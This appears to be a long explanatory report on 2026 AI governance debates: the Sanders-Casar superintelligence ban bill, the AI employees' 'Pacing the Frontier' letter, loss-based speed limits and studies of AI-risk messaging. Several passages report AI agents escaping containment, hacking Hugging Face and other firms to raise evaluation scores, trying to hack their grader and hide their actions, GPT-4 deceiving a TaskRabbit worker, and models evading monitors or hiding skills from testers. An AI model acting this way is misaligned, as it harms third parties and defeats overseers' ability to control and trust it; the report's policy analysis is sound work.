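A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before one exists, so Sanders and Casar added a list of earlier warning signs to their bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for use inside a company.

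Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally opposes such regulation, argued that AI systems already in use have these traits. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

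If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the pace without that contribution would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster, and perhaps twice as fast. A doubling is surely a great acceleration, but whether a third is enough is debatable, and the quoted text contains no figure that a court could use to settle it. The estimate also covers a whole company's use of AI, while the trait has to belong to a particular system.

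The word "automate" could mean doing the whole process without people or doing only parts of it. Anthropic's models met only the second definition, since its researchers still had plenty to do. The sponsors favoured that wider reading in September, when they said in a press release that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Other traits on the list are easier to meet. One is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, Reason reports. In his announcement, Sanders had referred to an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Another trait is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed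 by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and GPT-4 had already deceived the TaskRabbit worker in 2023.

Reason's criticism is therefore correct, at least for the leading labs' systems. A judge might interpret some traits more narrowly, for instance by counting only deception serious enough to help a system escape control. But on an ordinary reading, the bill would outlaw a model that FLI was content to leave on sale when it called for a pause.

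It is less clear that this was a mistake. The sponsors cited current models' capabilities as a reason for the bill, and they may have wanted to ban such models until somebody fixed them. Their summary has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if the bill concerned only future systems. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If the traits cover most leading models, the separate pause on advanced AI would add little, because it would mostly stop work on systems that were already illegal.

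### How the disagreements came back

People can sign a petition with different systems in mind and face no penalty for misreading it, but a law that threatens prison has to make clear in advance what is illegal. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required people stopped by the police while loitering to show "credible and reliable" identification, because the law did not explain what would count and so left each officer to decide. An undefined ban on superintelligence would have the same fault, since prosecutors would decide which models counted as superintelligent.

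In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases, and that constitutions depend on this. Drafters can promise freedom of speech and leave later courts to decide how it applies to libel. FLI's statement worked in much the same way, but the bill had to address particular cases.

Gary Marcus's reaction shows that someone can accept a call for a pause and still oppose the bill. On 3 September Sanders posted a message calling for "an immediate global PAUSE on advanced AI development". The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that he was "OK with the tweet" but that the proposal went too far. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and still wanted the AI agency he had recommended to the Senate in 2023. He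 objected that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would adopt it alone. He had signed the pause letter despite his reservations, but he would not do the same for a law.

Both of his objections concern questions that FLI had postponed. Its statement allows the prohibition to be lifted eventually, which suited both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who never wanted one. Sanders and Casar dropped both of FLI's conditions and made the ban permanent. They therefore did not have to define scientific consensus or public buy-in, but they could no longer count on the support of everyone who had signed hoping those conditions would be met.

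FLI had also not said which government should act. Roll Call reported that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, but the domestic ban would not depend on reaching one. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

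*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted two supporters who still backed the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, Swante Scholz, thought that on the present course the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that can accept a definition that covers too much rather than risk one that covers too little.

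The sponsors left many of the safety rules to the department but wrote the traits that define superintelligence into the bill themselves, perhaps because they did not trust a future administration to do it. Trump had told the UN that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Congress could have put off the hard questions again by making the department write the definition too, much as the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold.

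### "Ban RSI"

By November Casar was promoting a smaller measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate about Anthropic. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be "a really important priority" for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes.

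Of these proposals, a ban on recursive self-improvement comes closest to specifying a path to harm. Greg Colbourn had raised the same danger in the 2023 forum debate about the pause letter. The ban would apply only to what happens inside AI companies, and it would not restrict a model for passing exams or finding new drugs, however clever it was.

When the interviewer asked what this would mean in practice, Casar referred to the bill he had already introduced with Sanders. According to Reason, however, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition. The closest thing to a definition is the trait about automating or accelerating research, but engineers at AI companies already use models to write and test code. A skinny bill would therefore need to specify how much AI may contribute to building a new model and how an inspector would check.

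The full bill, S. 5493, has not become law. Cappelletti wrote that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, and could rewrite the traits when they did.

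## The 2026 letter from AI company employees, and how a limit on AI could be measured

Employees of AI companies had publicly raised the same worry before Casar proposed to ban AI that builds better AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on what might happen once AI systems can do AI research themselves. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. The list had 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. By early December, two of the signatories, the heads of science at OpenAI and Anthropic, were publicly debating how to measure which AI systems are too powerful, a question FLI had left open in 2023.

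### The danger the employees described

The employees wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The employees found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone down together.

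FLI's 2023 letter warned of an "out-of-control race" but didn't explain why the next model would be more dangerous than the last. The employees' 2026 letter described a mechanism in which AI that does research helps build a successor that is better at research. Skeptics can test the first step by finding out how much of these companies' research AI already does.

The employees did not describe what a system beyond human control would do, and "emerging risks" could mean almost anything. Their letter is vaguer about the harm than the extinction statement, or even FLI's four questions.

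Some signers were blunter in the personal comments published with the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, pointed out that AI agents could already find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which might allow large-scale cyberattacks. Gao and Song could sign the same letter despite having very different fears.

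### Why they asked for tools and not a slowdown

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this was one of the letter's main strengths, because people could sign it whether or not they thought it was time to act.

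In 2025, Dean Ball objected that FLI's superintelligence statement was too vague for governments to turn into policy. By July 2026 he worked at OpenAI, and he signed the employees' letter. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The employees' request deals with two of the objections to the pause letter. One was that FLI had given no method for verifying a pause, and the employees asked governments to help develop such methods. The other came from Senator Blumenthal, who opposed a pause because he thought foreign rivals would keep going, and the employees asked for an international effort.

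The employees avoided the other objections. Aaronson had asked why FLI wanted a six-month pause and how anyone would know when to resume, but the employees did not have to answer because they did not propose a pause. They also did not define which systems the tools should apply to. Whoever builds the tools will have to settle these questions.

There is still a good case for preparing first. If governments start developing ways to verify a slowdown now, they will have them ready when the next policy window, in Kingdon's sense, opens.

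The request also required little of the companies, since a company can support research into slowing down for years without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within about a day. OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". FLI had replied to a similar remark in 2023 with "That point is now".

The biologists had promised in 1974 to stop their own experiments. The AI company employees could have asked their employers for something similar, but they addressed the US government instead. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

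By the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz quoted. These shares are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and employees who did not sign may still have agreed with the letter. The signatories' seniority probably mattered more than their number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, although he had not signed the pause letter. Laura Weidinger of Google, whose work on the social risks of language models FLI had cited in 2023, also signed.

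Some news reports missed the distinction that had attracted signatories. A CNN story published by ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that they wanted tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary".

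### Arguments over the wording

Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause. He liked the passage on automated research and the admission that society might need to buy time, but he objected to the opening claim that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 per cent and others above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

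His best point was about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take it to mean current problems, such as models that break out of test environments, while signatories meant future AI that replicates, builds its own factories and crushes humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved, because he thought a plainer text would have lost signatures. Mowshowitz was not speaking for the drafters, so his explanation is an informed guess, as was his similar claim about FLI in 2023.

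Soares suggested saying instead that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". This is hardly longer than the original, and "may" leaves room for doubt. Mowshowitz also preferred it, but thought "stop" would have put off many people who accepted "pace". The employees may therefore have given up some clarity about the remedy, as well as the harm, to get more signatures.

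Another critic, Tim Fist, pointed out that the letter did not specify the interventions or give evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers. He suggested starting with transparency, more expertise in government and better enforcement of limits on chip exports.

Two commenters on Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether the letter would work. One argued that employees' letters succeed when they pressure management, and that the US government would not hand decisions about a military technology to international bodies. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that policymakers do not know which warnings matter, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

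The US government has since taken some steps toward what the employees wanted, though it is unclear what part the letter played. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He added that an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

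### A harm that had already happened

On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that Sanders later cited. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

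FLI had nothing like this to cite in 2023, when GPT-4 had failed ARC's test of whether it could copy itself. By July 2026, people warning about AI could cite a real loss of control, with a known developer and known victims.

The employees did not mention this failure in their letter, although it was the best available example of their concern. They may have settled the text before the disclosure, since collecting more than a thousand names takes time. OpenAI's staff may also have been reluctant to sign a description of their employer's failure.

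Amodei used it six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Chen (2026) covered on 12 September in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

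He conceded that nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

This is much more specific than anything in the pause letter. It includes a harm, a way it could happen and a date, so by September 2027 people will be able to check whether agents have become that capable. It depends on abilities continuing to grow at the recent pace and on companies not correcting the faults first. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is building such agents, so he is better informed than most critics and has more to gain from rules that suit the company.

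He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and deal with the problem of verifying compliance.

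Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. In his view, the models were too weak to act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them to make later systems safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

His point is somewhat persuasive about laboratory research, though GPT-4 had already deceived the TaskRabbit worker. It is weaker about governments, which could have used the time to work on methods for verifying a slowdown. The employees said in 2026 that the world still lacked such methods.

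In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

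A limit on the speed of AI development needs a unit of measurement. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, noted that nobody had answered the obvious question of what to measure since Amodei's September essay, until OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a number.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the second and so on up to the last, p_N, then:

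perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

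Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 and 0.69 for the two models above. Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models, measured on some of the company's unpublished code. The right-hand column gives the equivalent perplexities, assuming the figures are natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
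| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

He suggested that companies adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. In principle, this answers Aaronson's question about when to resume, though someone still has to set the milestone.

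### GPT-4's power as a number

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret in 2023 but later published a figure for the model's loss, even though such figures help competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged. With that figure, "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean a loss below 0.91.

Loss has a practical advantage over most other measures because a company can forecast it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and so could probably tell before a training run whether the model would cross the limit. A loss threshold would also stay useful longer than a fixed compute threshold, because companies need less computation to train an equally good model as methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

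But Mowshowitz also noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for good results, such as solving a problem. Loss measures only pretraining, and most of OpenAI's progress between those two models came from reinforcement learning.

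On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his first objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of ability.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

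A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable by this index. Compute thresholds have the same fault, as had been clear from Claude 3 Opus. The February 2025 paper *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* had already argued that regulation would become more complex once companies reached the limits of what pretraining alone could do.

### How a company could get around the limit

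Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its loss by altering how it trains or tests a model. For example, the result depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose another model splits the four-token text above into two tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is the square root of 256, or 16, which is four times worse than the first model's, even though both predicted the text equally well.

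*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying each model's loss by its number of tokens to get a total for the whole text, then converting the totals to a common token count. In the example, both models come out at 4. The correction works only if the models are tested on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan thought outsiders could compare how fast the companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

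His third objection was that a cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he thought might be more dangerous. This worry is understandable given the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were trying to raise their scores.

A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares downloadable models that have the same perplexity. These improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. Ivanov warned that they might not, especially if companies shifted effort to the later stages of training.

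### Limits relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before AI passed each threshold. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

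Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A threshold that companies may cross only after proving a model safe is a real limit if somebody independent judges the proof, but Altman and Brockman named no outside body to judge it.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people. Someone would have to decide which loss counts as too far above human ability, much as a court would have to interpret "human performance" in the Sanders and Casar bill. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company under a limit of 0.70 would therefore know exactly which models it may not train without knowing what those models might do.

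Anthropic preferred measures closer to the feared harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. In December Kaplan suggested combining several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring. Unlike loss, that ability is dangerous in itself, but it is hard to test because a model that is good at evading monitors may also hide its skill from testers. Kaplan wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies to help, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November.

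## How vague and concrete warnings affect news coverage and public opinion

Perplexity and training compute are measures for specialists, but most of the letters were also meant for the public. Tegmark wanted the pause letter to make alarm about AI respectable, while critics such as Gebru and Bender feared that it would distract from the harm AI was already doing. Neither side had evidence in 2023, but researchers have since tested the critics' fear on more than 10,000 people and found little sign that reading about extinction makes individuals care less about present harms. There is less research on whether detailed warnings work better than vague ones, and the results are mixed.

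### Testing the distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

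Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

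Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

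| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
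| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but there was little sign that they distracted people from present harms. Only one rating of those harms fell. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. In February, the headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too, perhaps because alarm about one danger from AI spreads to others.

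The June experiment was partly an attempt to repeat the May one, but the fall in impact did not reappear. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. The experiments differed, however. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement about each kind of risk, while the June participants rated all the statements.

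Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read, but expected the impact of both to be about equally large. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, headlined *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is therefore only partly right in its headline. In the same release, Hoes said more cautiously that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

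The experiments measured opinions only once, just after people had read five headlines, and months of alarming news might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas critics were worried about attention and money, which are limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but based their published test of the hypothesis on the ratings.

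### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Discussion of extinction could crowd out other subjects in newspapers and parliamentary committees, which have limited space and time, even if no reader became less worried about those subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

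*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the hypothesis into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to bring more hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and let companies steer public discussion towards the future. For each step, we need to know whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it drew attention from present harms. Executives may be prominent in policy debates simply because they run the companies that make the products. The paper also notes that companies show strong concern about present harms that could damage their brands.

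Money is the easiest of these to trace. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, raising its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly about present harms.

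These grants make it hard to argue that talk of extinction caused a collapse in funding for the critics' work. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing in 2023, so the critics might have received even more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so any change in their priorities could have affected later grants instead.

The evidence from governments is mixed. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk covered dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies were better placed to deal with the harms it had left out. That may be true, but critics had feared this kind of choice.

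### Which risks the press reported

Studies of news coverage should show whether talk of extinction took over the news. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. Its choices mostly matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 that they had sorted by hand.

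The table gives the percentage of American articles that reported each of four kinds of risk. An article can appear in more than one row.

| Risk | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| False information | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

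Extinction and loss of control belong to a fifth category, the safety and failures of AI systems, which appeared in 20 per cent of American articles. The share for extinction alone must be lower, because the category also includes ordinary faults, such as chatbot safeguards that are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets mostly reported ordinary faults, while right-leaning ones were more likely to write about extinction.

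Outlets also meant different things when they wrote about the same risk, such as discrimination. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, while right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had found, partly because many were behind paywalls. The percentages also combine almost three years of news, so they don't show whether coverage changed after the pause letter. They still show that reporters wrote about present harms far more often than one would expect if coverage of extinction had displaced coverage of those harms.

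A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), did look at change over time. The researchers read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk (a concrete problem in the present or near future) and 11 as mainly about long-term risk (hypothetical or existential danger). The other 32 were not mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but pieces about short-term risk increased more.

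One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term warnings, and none came from a computer scientist or a politician. One of the researchers had also written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified both. Seventy-four articles from one country are too few to show much about newspapers elsewhere, and opinion editors may choose differently from news editors.

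### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

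Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about tangible risks. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. They give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that might set off the first reaction. These explanations are plausible, but the test showed only which messages people preferred, not why.

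The researchers also have an interest in the results, because they work for organisations that want to build public pressure for AI regulation. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the findings as a response to extinction warnings failing to mobilise people. But the researchers' bias is hard to predict. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. They also paid for a method that could have produced embarrassing results, and published the result for every theme.

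A more serious problem is that jobs and extinction differ in more than how concrete they are. Losing a job is familiar, affects one household and could happen next year. To test the effect of detail alone, researchers would have to describe the same danger both vaguely and precisely. The closest this test comes is comparing existential risk with weapons of mass destruction, which are one specific way for AI to kill large numbers of people. Weapons scored higher, which suggests that naming a specific way AI could cause harm may help. However, a weapon need not threaten the whole species, and the researchers think that worries about global security that month raised the score.

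Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score rises to about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found the theme mattered more than the style.

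People can worry about extinction and still rank it last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. These levels are almost the same, and differences appear only when people have to choose between concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, because their respondents did not have to choose.

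Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. FLI had used a similar case in its 2023 FAQ, but not in the letter. The timing suggests that one identifiable victim can draw more attention to regulation than a warning of danger to everyone, although other news that month may have contributed.

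### When detail makes a danger feel close

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied detail more directly in two preregistered experiments, neither about AI risk. They built a system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. It asks about the person's circumstances, writes an opening, and suggests phrases as the person continues. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut funding for medical training. In the other, with 894 people, those using it wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life.

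The researchers compared these writers with two other groups. One read a story by an expert on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the problem felt to their own life and what they thought of the policy. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.8 large.

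| Writing about one's own life, compared with | Closeness: science funding | Closeness: satellites | Policy views: science funding | Policy views: satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both problems feel much closer. It changed views on satellite security considerably but had little effect on views about science funding, where the estimated effect of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. In the science experiment, the effects were also larger among people who knew little about the subject.

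An open letter cannot be about each reader's own life, so the expert's story is more like what FLI could have published. Subtracting one row from the other gives a rough estimate of the story's own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, the story made the problems feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but it changed policy views by only −0.06 and 0.13. A vivid example can make a danger feel real without doing much to persuade people to support a remedy. However, the story about science funding was not a warning, because it described a girl whom researchers had cured of cancer.

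Some participants also found the details hard to believe. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason they gave both for why the science story worked and for why it did not. Some thought nobody would wait that long, while others believed in the wait but not that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 37 per cent of the substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The forum user titotal reacted similarly in 2023 to the claim that GPT-5 might make GPT-6 on its own. The satellite stories still changed people's minds on average.

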